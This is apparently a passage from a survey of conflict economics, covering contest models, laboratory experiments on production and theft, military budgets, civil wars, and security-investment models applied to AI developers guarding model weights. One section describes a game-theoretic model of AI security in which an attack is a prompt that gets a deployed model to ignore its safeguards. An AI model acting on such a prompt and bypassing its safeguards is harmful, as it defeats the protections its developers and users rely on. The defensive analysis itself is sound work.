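Garfinkel and colleagues compare the model with three rivalries but don't claim that history proves it. Britain kept trading with Germany until the First World War, while preparing for a possible war, because Germany was its second-largest export market. The United States had less to lose by cutting off Japan, which imported 90% of its petroleum, two thirds of it from America. After the Second World War, the United States restricted exports to the Soviet bloc much sooner, after concluding that it had waited too long with Japan. The effect of the size of the gains from trade cannot be isolated in these cases, because other factors, such as Japan's invasion of French Indochina, also shaped the decisions.

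Arming is a gamble for the smaller contestant in a race. In the example with a 50% chance of conflict, the smaller country begins with 20% of total income but contributes only 15% of future output because it has spent so much on arms. If peace lasts, it falls further behind and gets 12 units, compared with 20 if both countries had known there would be no conflict. If conflict comes, it gets 28. The model treats the chance of conflict as fixed, but the smaller country would have a strong reason to start a conflict.

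## Laboratory experiments

Laboratory experiments test whether people work out their best reply to a rival, as the equilibria in these models assume. Experimenters give participants tokens worth real money, set the rules of the contest, and compare the equilibrium with what participants spend on fighting. Real conflicts seldom allow this comparison, because nobody knows exactly how decisive they are or how much each side spent.

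### Producing or fighting

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 sessions with 279 people. In each round, two people divided their budgets between production and appropriation. Production determined their joint income, and appropriation determined each person's share of it.

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, report that incomes in this experiment were less unequal than the starting budgets under the rules Durham and colleagues used to test for the paradox of power, so the poorer side gained relative to the richer side. When the rules favored appropriation more strongly, people produced less, as the benchmark model predicts for greater decisiveness.

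Durham and colleagues found that behavior was far closer to the equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome, in which a pair maximizes its joint income. But people fought somewhat less than the equilibrium predicts, especially when they faced the same partner throughout. Choices in the sixteenth round were further from the equilibrium than choices overall, and when one person deviated from it, the partner tended to deviate in the same direction. Durham and colleagues think the pairs may have been learning to cooperate.

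Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013) found in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* that people can also learn to fight harder. In their experiment, 76 people divided a budget between production and conflict. A lottery under the ratio form with m = 1 chose the winner, who then decided how much of the loser's production to take. If neither side spent anything on conflict, both kept everything. In equilibrium, each side spends half its budget on conflict.

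When opponents changed every round, average spending on conflict rose from 52% of the budget in the first round to 72% in the tenth. Winners took 98% of what the losers had produced. In the tenth round, 80% of participants spent more than half their budget on conflict. Misjudging the opponent cannot explain this, because a risk-neutral person who cares only about money would not spend more than half in this game, whatever they believed about the opponent's spending. People who had a lower chance of winning than their opponent tended to spend more in the next round, while people who had a higher chance did not cut back.

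Spending also depended on the exact rules. It averaged 69% when winners had to take everything and 63% when they could choose. When the players shared production in proportion to their spending, with no lottery, spending averaged 58%. Neither variant showed an upward trend. Durham and colleagues also used proportional shares, which may be one reason they found less fighting.

With a fixed opponent, average spending fell to 38%, but few pairs were close to that average. Of the 38 pairs, 13 reached a lasting peace and spent nothing from the fourth round until near the end. The other 25 never had a peaceful round and spent 55% on average. Pairs that started out fighting reached peace only after a round in which one player spent nothing. If the other player then won and took relatively little, peace followed 44% of the time, compared with 6% if the winner took more. These percentages come from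 only 33 cases.

Players could risk disarming first because they stood to lose only one round's production and received a new budget in the next round. If an AI developer relaxed its security as a peaceful gesture and its model weights were stolen, a new budget would not undo the theft.

### Guarding and stealing

In the experiments above, the same spending served for both attack and defense. Carter and Anderton (2001), in *An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation*, used Grossman and Kim's model to separate the two. A defender first divided a budget between production and defense. An attacker saw this choice and then divided its own budget between production and predation. Each pairing lasted one round, and participants played eight rounds.

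The model predicts that as attack becomes more effective, the attacker first spends nothing on predation, then its whole budget, and then only part of it. Spending falls in the last stage because a very effective attacker can take most of the output with a small effort. Subjects' behavior moved clearly toward these predictions, mostly within the first several rounds. An earlier version, *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton and Carter, 1997), suggested that standard game theory may suit the study of conflict particularly well.

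In an experiment by Duffy and Kim, ten students at the University of Pittsburgh chose in each of 30 rounds whether to be producers or predators, and the producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defense. The payoffs depended on the number of predators and on the producers' average level of defense. Predation was 3.4 times as effective as defense. In equilibrium, seven of the ten become predators and the producers spend 70% of their time on defense. Each predator then earns $0.60 per round and each producer $0.41. If all ten produced and spent no time on defense, each would earn $6, but if one of them switched to predation, that student would earn $54.

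In other sessions, an eleventh student acted as a government and announced a level of defense that bound all the producers. The other students then chose whether to produce or prey. The government earned the same as a producer. The table shows averages over the last ten rounds, with three sessions of each kind.

| | Predicted defense | Actual defense | Predicted predators | Actual predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
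| No government | 70% | 56% | 7 | 7.5 |
| Government | 80% | 79% | 0 | 0.6 |

Without a government, producers spent too little on defense. Most of the shortfall came from one session, in which defense averaged only 29%. In two rounds of that session, all ten students chose to be predators, so there was nothing to steal and everyone earned nothing. Defense in the other two sessions was close to the prediction.

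Duffy and Kim say that the government's role was to prevent free-riding, but producers couldn't gain at each other's expense by defending less, because they all earned the same amount, based on average defense. Mistakes and poor coordination are more likely explanations. Mistakes about defense also cost producers little. With seven predators, they earned $0.34 each if they averaged 50% defense, seven cents less than at 70%.

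The government sessions show that a small cut in defense can end deterrence. At 80% defense, a lone predator would earn $0.93 and a producer $1.20, so nobody gains by becoming a predator. At 70%, the predator would earn $2.26 and the producer $1.80. All three governments found the 80% level, on average by the tenth round, but later tried 70%, hoping everyone would keep producing and earn more. Each time, between four and eight of the ten students became predators. A company that has had no recent break-ins may be tempted in the same way to spend less on security.

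Deterrence was worthwhile here even though it took 80% of producers' time, because students who gave up predation became producers. An outside thief who gives up adds nothing to the defender's output, so the same level of defense might not be worthwhile for a company. The experiment also cannot separate the benefits of government from those of visibility, because the government's choice was public and irreversible as well as binding on everyone.

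Two other experiments suggest that the effects of protection depend on who provides it. Bruner and Oxoby (2008), in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?*, varied the security of property in a two-person game and found that stronger property rights reduced conflict and increased investment. In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, people could produce, trade and steal from one another at no cost. Giving them the option of private protection made outcomes worse on average. Some groups did well without outside enforcement, when members persuaded one another that everyone would gain if nobody stole.

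### Attackers against defenders

Psychologists often use a simpler contest with no production. *Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) describes this contest, in which an attacker and a defender start with equal budgets and each secretly choose how much to spend. If the attacker spends more, it takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, each side keeps what it did not spend.

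Defenders usually spend more than attackers in these experiments. Incentives alone can explain this, as in Chowdhury and Topolyan's model of theft. An attacker that stays out of the contest keeps its whole budget, while a defender that spends too little can lose everything. *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024) calculates the equilibrium when each side has a budget of 20. Both sides randomize their spending. Attackers spend 5 on average and stay out 40% of the time, while defenders spend 7 on average and spend nothing only 5% of the time. On average, the attacker ends up with 20, no more than it started with, and the defender with 8.

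Both sides spend more than the equilibrium predicts, and this needs explaining. With budgets of 10, neither side spends more than 6 in equilibrium, but De Dreu and colleagues report that people often do. The two sides together lose about 40% of their wealth, compared with 30% in the equilibrium with budgets of 20. Attacks succeed about 30% of the time, as predicted.

Empathy and careful thought seem to restrain attackers. *Psychological Constraints on Aggressive Predation in Economic Contests* (De Dreu, Giacomantonio and colleagues, 2019) found that people with more empathy or concern for others attacked less often and less forcefully. People who decided quickly, or who had to do a demanding mental task at the same time, attacked more forcefully but not more often. The more considerate and deliberate attackers won less often but ended up with more money.

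Some of these findings are correlations between traits and behavior, and empathetic people may differ in other ways too. Other experiments changed people's mental state directly. According to the 2021 review, people who received the hormone oxytocin spent less on attack. Temporarily disrupting a brain region linked to self-control made attacks more frequent.

None of this explains excessive defense. In the 2019 experiments, neither empathy nor decision time predicted how much people spent on defense, and neither oxytocin nor the brain disruption changed that amount. The 2021 review suggests that defenders may be too pessimistic about attackers' intentions and prefer spending too much to spending too little. Another possibility is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

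### Does ownership make people fight harder?

*Property Rights and Loss Aversion in Contests* (Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam, 2018) tested the effect of loss aversion by changing only the description of a contest. The same two people, each with 180 tokens, competed for a prize of 180 tokens over 25 rounds, under the ratio form with m = 1. In equilibrium, each spends 45 tokens, however the prize is described.

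When neither person held the prize at the start, average spending was 54. When each started with a prize and the loser had to give theirs up, it was 72. When only one person started with the prize, the holder spent 66 and the challenger 59.

The difference between 54 and 72 is good evidence that framing matters, since the money at stake was the same. The evidence that holders fight harder than challengers is weaker. A simple test gave a 7% probability of seeing a difference this large by chance, though the difference became clearer after Chowdhury and colleagues controlled for earlier bids and personal characteristics.

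Their model of loss aversion also fits only part of the data. If losing the prize counts λ times as much as gaining it, the model predicts that two people who could each lose a prize will spend λ times as much as two who could only gain one, and that holders will spend λ times as much as challengers. The first comparison implies a λ of 1.34, but the second implies only 1.11. Chowdhury and colleagues add spite to the model to explain why challengers bid more than it predicts. Loss aversion over the prize also cannot explain why people who could lose only their bids spent 19% more than the equilibrium amount.

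Loss aversion can reduce spending. In *Loss Aversion and Rent-Seeking*, more loss-averse people spent less on a contest, though everyone still spent more than predicted. The results can be reconciled if people sometimes think mainly about losing the prize and sometimes about losing the money they bid. A company's managers may likewise see a security budget either as protection for something they own or as a sure loss of money. Loss aversion would increase their spending in the first case and reduce it in the second.

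### Adding production to attack and defense

Reddmann and colleagues combined production, defense and attack in one experiment. They compared the attacker-defender contest with a version in which either side could also pay a fixed amount to produce. Paying less than that amount produced nothing.

In one illustration, each side has a budget of 4, and production costs 3 and returns 5. A defender that spends nothing on defense can produce and end with 6. If it spends 1 on defense, it can produce and end with 5. If it spends 2, it cannot afford production and ends with 2. The first unit of defense therefore reduces the defender's wealth by 1, and the second reduces it by 3.

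The model predicts that production will reduce attacks only when it is cheap, because defenders can then produce and still protect themselves. When production is expensive, defenders who produce have little left for protection. This makes them attractive targets, and attackers shift from production to attack.

For the version that Reddmann and colleagues used in the experiment, theory predicts that adding production barely changes average attack spending, from 5.0 to 4.9, but lowers defense spending from 7.0 to 5.8. In the experiment, the option to produce reduced spending on conflict, but attacks continued, so defenders kept spending on defense when they could have been producing. When production was comparatively difficult, attacks persisted and the gap in final wealth between attackers and defenders widened.

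Training an advanced AI model resembles expensive production, since a developer that can afford only half of a planned training run may get much less than half the benefit. A developer may lose almost nothing by moving a little money to security, but have to give up the run if it moves slightly more. The smooth formulas in the earlier models don't capture this abrupt change. But a company, unlike the participants, can often borrow money or delay the run.

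### Why people overspend

One of the most common findings in contest experiments is that people spend more than the equilibrium amount, but the excess varies widely. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) showed that it can depend heavily on people's budgets. Groups of three competed for a prize of 180 tokens, with an equilibrium bid of 40. People with 90 tokens to spend bid 46 on average, people with 180 bid 70, and people with 540 bid 46. The table compares these results with those of the other experiments.

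| Experiment | Predicted spending, as share of budget | Actual spending relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Kim, defense without government | 70% | 80% |
| Lacomba and colleagues, changing opponents | 50% | 126% |
| Lacomba and colleagues, fixed opponent | 50% | 76% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, neither holds the prize | 25% | 119% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, both hold a prize | 25% | 160% |
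| Baik and colleagues, budget of 90 | 44% | 116% |
| Baik and colleagues, budget of 180 | 22% | 174% |
| Baik and colleagues, budget of 540 | 7% | 115% |

Random error is the simplest explanation. Someone who chose at random would spend half the budget on average. Mistakes should therefore raise spending when the prediction is below half and lower it when the prediction is above half. This fits most of the results in the table, including the low defense in Duffy and Kim's experiment.

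But error cannot fully explain the overspending. People with 540 tokens had the most room to overspend, yet they overspent no more than those with 90. In Lacomba and colleagues' experiment, the prediction was exactly half the budget, but people who faced changing opponents moved further above it as they gained experience.

Baik and colleagues suggest that larger budgets also make people feel richer, so winning matters less to them. To test this, they gave another group 180 tokens to bid with and a separate payment that it could not bid. This group bid less than people who had only the 180 tokens, and about as much as people with 540 tokens. Wealth can therefore explain why overspending fell at the largest budget, but not why people overspent at all.

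Some participants may also be willing to pay more than the prize is worth in money because they enjoy winning or dislike seeing an opponent do better. These preferences could explain the escalation that Lacomba and colleagues saw, which mistaken beliefs could not. If so, the extra spending may not be a mistake from the participant's point of view, though it still wastes resources.

No single explanation accounts for all of these results, so no standard correction can turn a model's prediction into a forecast of real spending. The experiments do not show that organizations generally overspend on security. In the clearest case of too little defense, adequate defense required most of the producers' time.

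### What the experiments leave untested

The stakes in these experiments were small. Participants in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment earned about £8.40 for 45 minutes. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, an online study in 51 countries, each side's whole budget for a decision was worth ten minutes of the average local wage. Such broad samples improve on the student-only samples of many other experiments, but they do not show how executives or officials behave when a mistake could cost billions of dollars. Larger stakes might make people calculate more carefully or make them more afraid of losing.

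Participants also knew the rules unusually well. Duffy and Kim's students had a printed table of payoffs and had to pass a quiz before starting. An AI developer doesn't know how much another security engineer reduces the chance of theft, and it may never learn that a theft took place. *Security under Uncertainty* (2017) hid the odds from some defenders and varied how the attacker behaved. People found it harder to defend against attackers who adapted to them than against attackers who chose at random. Real intruders adapt, so performance against a fixed or random opponent probably overstates how well people would defend a real network.

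Most participants made decisions alone, but in a company, the people who want faster research usually have to bargain over the budget with a different group responsible for security. In all the contests described here, a thief also gained only what the victim lost, whereas someone who steals model weights takes a copy. An experiment could test the effect of this difference by letting thieves copy production and paying participants partly according to their rank.

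## What military budgets and civil conflicts show

States at war face the choice that the models describe, and their military budgets offer a rough test of the predictions.

### Russia and Ukraine

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2025) estimate that Ukraine, fighting Russia's invasion, spent $64.7 billion on its military in 2024, or 34% of GDP, and that Russia spent $149 billion, or 7.1%. Their figures, published in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), imply that Russia's economy was about 11 times as large as Ukraine's, but Russia spent only 2.3 times as much on its military. For 2025, SIPRI (2026) estimates military spending of $84.1 billion for Ukraine, or 40% of GDP, and $190 billion for Russia, or 7.5%.

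The pattern fits the paradox of power, in which the poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. The models predict the amounts less accurately. The table compares the figures with three predictions for economies that differ in size by a factor of 11, with m = 1 and equal unit costs.

| | Ukraine, share of GDP | Russia, share of GDP | Russian spending relative to Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
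| Actual, 2024 | 34% | 7.1% | 2.3 |
| Actual, 2025 | 40% | 7.5% | 2.3 |
| Benchmark model, all output contestable | 100% | 22% | 2.5 |
| Benchmark model, 11% of output contestable | 34% | 3% | 1.0 |
| Separate attack and defense | 28% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

If all output is contestable, the benchmark predicts the ratio of Russia's spending to Ukraine's about correctly, but it predicts roughly three times what each side actually spends. Lowering the contestable share until the prediction matches Ukraine's spending makes the prediction for Russia too low.

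The last row uses Chowdhury and Topolyan's model of theft. It comes close to Ukraine's share but predicts that the defender will outspend the attacker, whereas Russia spent more than twice as much as Ukraine. The model can produce that ratio if Russia values winning at about 7.6 times Ukraine's output, and it then predicts that Ukraine will spend 41% of GDP, close to the actual figure for 2025. This is weak support for the model because it is a single match, obtained after adjusting the value of winning to fit the spending ratio. Russia's budget also pays for nuclear forces and other commitments unrelated to Ukraine.

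The war doesn't prove that being poorer made Ukraine fight harder, partly because Ukraine does not pay for the war alone. In 2024, it spent all of its tax revenue on the military and used foreign aid to pay for civilian spending. SIPRI also counts military aid as spending by the donor. Adding the $60 billion or more that Ukraine received in 2024 would raise its total military spending to $125 billion, or 84% of Russia's.

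In 2025, Ukraine's partners gave another $52.2 billion to support its state budget. If Ukraine had not received this money and had cut military spending by the same amount, it would still have spent about 15% of GDP on its military, twice Russia's share. Aid may explain much of the difference between the two countries' shares, but probably not all of it.

Another explanation is that Ukraine is fighting for its survival, and a rich country in that position could spend heavily too. Israel has far more resources than Hamas or Hezbollah, yet its military spending rose from 5.4% of GDP in 2023 to 8.8% in 2024 as it fought both.

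A proper test would compare cases in which wealth differed but the threat did not. In Ukraine's case, the threat changed while the country remained much poorer than Russia. In 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine was already much poorer but spent a smaller share of GDP on its military, 3.7% compared with Russia's 5.4%. The full-scale invasion explains the change since then better than Ukraine's relative poverty does.

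### Other rivals

Other pairs of rivals give mixed results. The table uses SIPRI's figures for 2025, with the size of each economy inferred from its military spending and that spending's share of GDP.

| Poorer and richer rival | Poorer side, share of GDP | Richer side, share of GDP | Ratio of economies | Ratio of military spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan and India | 2.9% | 2.3% | 10 | 7.7 |
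| Taiwan and China | 2.1% | 1.7% | 23 | 18 |
| Iran and Israel | 2.1% | 7.8% | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Iran and Saudi Arabia | 2.1% | 6.5% | 3.6 | 11 |

Pakistan and Taiwan spend slightly larger shares than their richer rivals, but still spend far less in total. Iran spends a much smaller share than either of its rivals, although its official budget leaves out parts of its drone and missile programs. Armenia spent a larger share than Azerbaijan, its richer rival, in 2024 and a smaller one in 2025.

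These comparisons don't refute the models either. The two-sided models assume that each side arms only against the other and pays for its own forces, but most of these states have several rivals and some have powerful allies. China, for example, arms against the United States as well as Taiwan, and Taiwan can hope for American help.

Military spending seems more closely related to active conflict than to relative wealth. Liang and colleagues report that countries with more than 1,000 conflict deaths in 2024 spent an average of 4.4% of GDP on their militaries, compared with 1.9% in countries without armed conflict. The direction of cause is unclear, since war raises military spending but heavily armed states may also be readier to fight.

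### Civil war and the secure part of the economy

Researchers can use civil wars to test another prediction, that people fight less when they can earn more by making things nobody can seize. *Butter, Guns and Ice-Cream* (Caruso, 2010) adds a secure product, called ice cream, to the usual guns and butter. Two sides fight over the butter, but each keeps all the ice cream it makes.

Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, m = 1, and putting x units into ice cream yields 4√x. In equilibrium, each side puts 16 units into ice cream, 42 into guns and 42 into butter. If ice cream production becomes 50% more productive, each side puts 36 units into it and cuts guns to 32. If instead the price of butter doubles, each side puts only 4 units into ice cream and raises guns to 48.

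Caruso tested this idea in sub-Saharan Africa, treating manufacturing as the secure sector. In *Differentials in Property Rights in a Two-Sector Economy* (2012), he explains that armed groups often fight over natural resources and cites a study of 265 civil conflicts that found battles concentrated near those resources. He contrasts Nigeria, whose governments focused on oil, with Indonesia, whose governments also supported farming and manufacturing. Nigeria has had a long conflict in the oil-rich Niger Delta.

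The 2010 study tracked countries over time and used a panel probit, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how various factors affect the probability that a country is in a civil war. Countries with larger manufacturing sectors were less likely to be in one.

This fits the model, but war also destroys factories and drives away investors. Chowdhury and Topolyan cite the same result as evidence that civil war shrinks manufacturing. The correlation alone cannot show how much of the causation runs in each direction.

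World prices can help with this problem, because an African civil war has little effect on the world price of manufactured goods. Caruso (2011), in *International Prices and Continuing Conflict*, studied 41 sub-Saharan countries from 1995 to 2006. Civil war was less common when the world price of manufactured goods had been higher the year before. Commodity prices showed no consistent relationship with war.

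The evidence is weaker than 480 observations would normally provide, because every country faces the same world price in a given year. The price therefore takes only 12 different values, and anything else that changed across the region in those years could have produced the pattern. The price index also covers exports from five rich countries. African countries buy many of these goods, so a higher price may hurt them rather than make their own factories more profitable. Caruso acknowledges that using the index this way requires a strong assumption.

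At the average world price of manufactures in the period, the estimates in Caruso's 2011 paper associate more manufacturing with less civil war, which is consistent with the 2010 finding. The coefficient on the size of the sector became positive when Caruso let the effect of manufacturing vary with its world price, but that coefficient describes the effect at a price index of 1, and the actual index was around 100.

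In *International Prices and Continuing Conflict*, a later version of the research, Caruso and Echevarria Coco measured arms imports and military spending, which are closer to the model's guns. They found that between 1980 and 2017, sub-Saharan countries imported fewer arms and spent less on their militaries when world prices of manufactures were higher. Higher prices for some commodities had the opposite association.

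Colombia provides more direct evidence on incentives. Caruso describes research by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas comparing parts of the country that produced different commodities. When coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s, violence rose in coffee-growing areas, where lower wages made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. When oil prices rose, violence increased in oil-producing areas, where there was more to seize.

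A fall in coffee prices could increase violence, mainly by reducing what people gave up by fighting, while a rise in oil prices could do so mainly by increasing what they could win. These opposite effects may explain why broad commodity price indexes give inconsistent results. Ciccone (2025) finds that agricultural prices affect even the deadliest civil wars, though the estimates depend on how the price index is built.

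### Groups that live by attack

Some armed groups produce nothing. Chowdhury and Topolyan suggest that small terrorist groups fit their corner equilibrium. They contrast these groups with larger ones that also run an economy, such as India's Maoist insurgents and the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army that produced drugs and collected taxes.

The larger groups are hard to reconcile with the model. Under the threshold described earlier, an attacker with less than 17% of the defender's resources should produce nothing if all output is contestable. The Maoists and the FARC surely had much less than 17% of the resources of the Indian and Colombian states.

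A small contestable share could reconcile the model with these cases. If insurgents can reach only 1% of a state's output, a group with more than about 0.25% of the state's budget has resources left over for production. Production and attack are also hard to separate for these groups. Growing coca is production, but taxing farmers at gunpoint is appropriation, so a group with a large "economy" may still get most of its income by taking it from others. These cases are only illustrations, since nobody has measured what share of their resources such groups devote to attack.

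If an attacker is a specialist, somewhat better defense will not make it attack less. In the earlier example, where the defender has 8 units of resources and the attacker has 1, the defender buys 2 units of defense. The attacker would keep spending everything it had on attack until defense reached 2.8 units, and would stop attacking altogether only at 4. Below 2.8, more defense helps only by making fewer attacks succeed. An AI developer facing a gang of full-time hackers might therefore see no fall in attempted break-ins after improving its security, even if the improvement was working.

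### Estimating the odds of winning

None of this evidence reveals the contest success function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of it in 2007, but economists have since estimated it from data on battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War.

The ratio form is fairly easy to estimate in principle. Adding a possible advantage for the first side, φ, and taking logarithms of the odds gives

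ln(p₁/p₂) = ln(φ/(1 − φ)) + m × ln(G₁/G₂)

A standard regression can estimate m from data on who won each battle and how large the forces were. It measures how quickly a side's odds of winning improve as its numerical advantage grows.

Battle data can also help to choose between the ratio and difference forms. Both are special cases of a broader formula:

ln(p₁/p₂) = k(G₁^(1−s) − G₂^(1−s)) / (1 − s)

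This formula is the difference form when s = 0 and becomes the ratio form, with m = k, as s approaches 1. Suppose that 20 units of force beat 10 units 67% of the time. The formula predicts that 110 units will beat 100 units 67% of the time if s is 0, 56% if s is 0.5, and 52% if s is close to 1. Data from battles of very different sizes are therefore especially useful for estimating s.

These estimates are an advance, but they carry over poorly to other conflicts. Commanders choose when to fight, and an outnumbered commander may fight only with some hidden advantage, such as good terrain. Suppose m is really 2, so an army twice the size of its opponent would win 80% of randomly chosen battles. If it wins only 65% of the battles that take place, because weaker armies avoid the rest, the regression would put m at about 0.9.

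Winning a battle also differs from winning a war, and troop numbers differ from budgets. Research on national budgets has found that higher military spending improves a country's chance of victory and modestly reduces the likelihood of conflict even 20 years later. This supports the assumption that arms affect outcomes, but it does not give a value of m that fits every kind of conflict.

Theorists still mostly choose m for convenience. In their 2026 revision, Skaperdas and Vaidya set it to 1 for most of their analysis. Even the battle estimates offer little guidance on theft from a computer network. An army can count the enemy's soldiers after a defeat, but a company may not know how much effort an intruder made or how many others tried and failed.

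## Formal models of security spending and AI races

Managers have to set a security budget without knowing how many people are trying to break in, or how hard they are trying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, dealt with this uncertainty by treating the threat as a fixed probability, like the chance of a fire. Their model became the standard one. Economists have since built models in which attackers respond to defenses, and others in which AI developers or states choose how fast to race. Few of these models connect security with speed, although a leading developer has to spend money on both.

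### A threat that does not react

Gordon and Loeb describe a firm with one set of information to protect. Its vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack would succeed if the firm spent nothing more on security. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), so the firm's net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

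Each dollar spent on security reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, so the firm should stop when the next dollar would reduce it by only a dollar. Suppose L is $400,000 and v is 0.5, so the expected loss is $200,000. Suppose also that spending $100,000 divides v by 2, spending $200,000 divides it by 3, and so on. The firm should then spend about $41,000, or 21% of the expected loss, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to 35%.

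The model's best-known result is that, for two broad families of S, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For example, if each unit of spending cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage, the best budget as a share of the expected loss is ln(bE)/(bE), where b is that rate and E is the expected loss. This share peaks at 1/e. With an expected loss of 100, the firm should spend 23 if each unit cuts the risk by about 10%, 37 if it cuts the risk by about 2.7%, and nothing if it cuts the risk by 1% or less. The best budget is small when security is very effective because a little spending removes most of the risk, and it is zero when security would cost more than the losses it prevents.

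Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the result to any S for which no dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), which restates the model, acknowledges that the rule can fail without this condition. Some important defenses don't meet it. For example, if a firm can avoid an expected loss of 100 only by building an isolated facility for 90, it should spend the 90.

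The limit also applies only to spending on top of existing security. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, where a firm would pay extra to avoid the risk, and the limit doesn't count harm to others. If a breach cost outsiders as much as it cost the firm, the ceiling would double to 74% of the firm's own expected loss. An AI developer whose stolen model could help criminals or a hostile state therefore shouldn't treat 37% as a cap.

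One of their less famous results may be more useful to a developer. With the second family of S, an L of $400,000 and one plausible value for how well security works, the firm should spend money only on information whose vulnerability is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, protection costs too much for what it achieves. A research idea that hundreds of employees already know may be that vulnerable, but model weights on a few servers probably aren't.

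### Attackers who respond

Later versions of the model change how attacks arrive. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for example, lets them come in clusters, but this does not model attackers who look at a firm's defenses and decide what to do. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds such an attacker by adapting a Cold War model of weapons deployment first posed at RAND around 1951.

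The defender moves first, buying defense that lowers the chance that any single attempt succeeds. The attacker then chooses how many attempts to make, at a fixed cost each. In one example, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and an attempt against an undefended system has a 75% chance of success. Buying z units of defense, at a cost of 1 each, cuts that chance to 0.75/(1 + z).

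A defender that expected exactly one attempt would follow Gordon and Loeb and spend 1.7, for an expected total cost of 4.5 including the remaining expected loss. But the attacker would respond with about 3.6 attempts, which would raise the chance of a breach to 69% and the defender's expected total cost to 8.6. The defender does better to spend 6.9, or 92% of the original expected loss, which is enough to make even the first attempt unprofitable.

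As defense increases, the number of attempts first rises and then falls. The attacker makes about 1.9 attempts against an undefended system and as many as 3.7 against a moderately defended one. A developer that sees more attempted break-ins after improving its security may be only partway to the level of defense that deters attacks.

Small changes in cost can also greatly change the best budget. If a unit of defense costs 1.33, the defender should still spend 9.2 to deter the attacker. At 1.40, it should spend only about 0.6 and accept that a breach is likely. Ebel and Mitra found similarly sharp changes as the system's initial vulnerability varied. An error in estimating the cost would do little harm in this example, because deterrence at 1.40 costs only 4% more in total than the best choice. A developer that especially fears a breach would have good reason to pay the difference.

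### Finding flaws and repairing them

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, split defense into two investments. They are concerned with deployed AI systems, where an attack may be a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

Testing can eventually remove every flaw if the number of flaws is fixed, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. With 1,000 flaws, each with at least a 1% chance of turning up in any round of testing, 991 rounds are enough to remove them all with 95% probability. Testing takes far fewer rounds when repairs generalize. If each round checks one of the 1,000 flaws at random, removing them all takes 7,485 rounds on average when each repair fixes only one flaw, and 519 when each repair fixes a family of ten. But if new attacks keep becoming possible, as when a model starts to accept longer inputs,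 some flaw may be open at every moment even though the defender eventually closes each one. The defender then has to consider whether anyone will look for it.

In their game, the defender first commits to a rate of finding flaws and a rate of repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker observes both and decides how much effort to put into searching. The two sides then race to find a flaw. If the attacker finds it first, it benefits until the defender repairs the system; otherwise nothing happens. The attacker's chance of winning the race follows the ratio form with a decisiveness of 1.

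The attacker stays away if

finding rate × repair rate ≥ (benefit per unit of time × search productivity) / cost of search

Search productivity here is how quickly a unit of effort finds a flaw. The two rates are multiplied together, so doubling either one has the same effect on deterrence. When their product is below the threshold, the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(product / threshold).

In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, both rates start at 1, the threshold is 4, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that the system is compromised. Depending on what faster finding and faster repair cost, the defender's best choice falls into one of five regimes:

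| Cost of faster finding | Cost of faster repair | Best choice | Finding rate | Repair rate | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Buy nothing more | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 8 | Faster finding only | 1.78 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | Faster repair only | 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Some of both | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 2 | Deter the attacker | 3.27 | 1.22 | 0% | 0 |

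The second and fourth rows differ only in the cost of repair. When repair is cheaper, the defender buys more repair and less finding, so break-ins are just as common but end sooner. A company that counted only break-ins would conclude that its investment in repair had achieved nothing.

Majumdar and Chavan solved the game for 25,921 combinations of the two costs, each between 0.125 and 16, and found all five regimes. Deterrence is best if faster finding costs no more than 1 or faster repair no more than 0.25. They separately checked the algebra by simulating one case from each regime, using random waiting times drawn from the same model. The results closely matched the formulas. For example, compromises occurred in 49.8% of baseline runs, against a predicted 50%. It remains unknown how often real defenders fall into each regime, because the costs and other values are illustrative.

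A defender may stop paying for deterrence when attacks become cheap enough. With finding at 0.6 and repair at 1.2, the defender needs no new investment if a unit of search costs the attacker 4 or more. When the cost is between 0.6 and 4, the defender pays for deterrence, and below 0.6 it tolerates attacks. At 0.125 it buys only faster repair. AI tools that make flaws easier to find could lead defenders to make the same changes, although the tools would also lower defenders' own cost of finding flaws.

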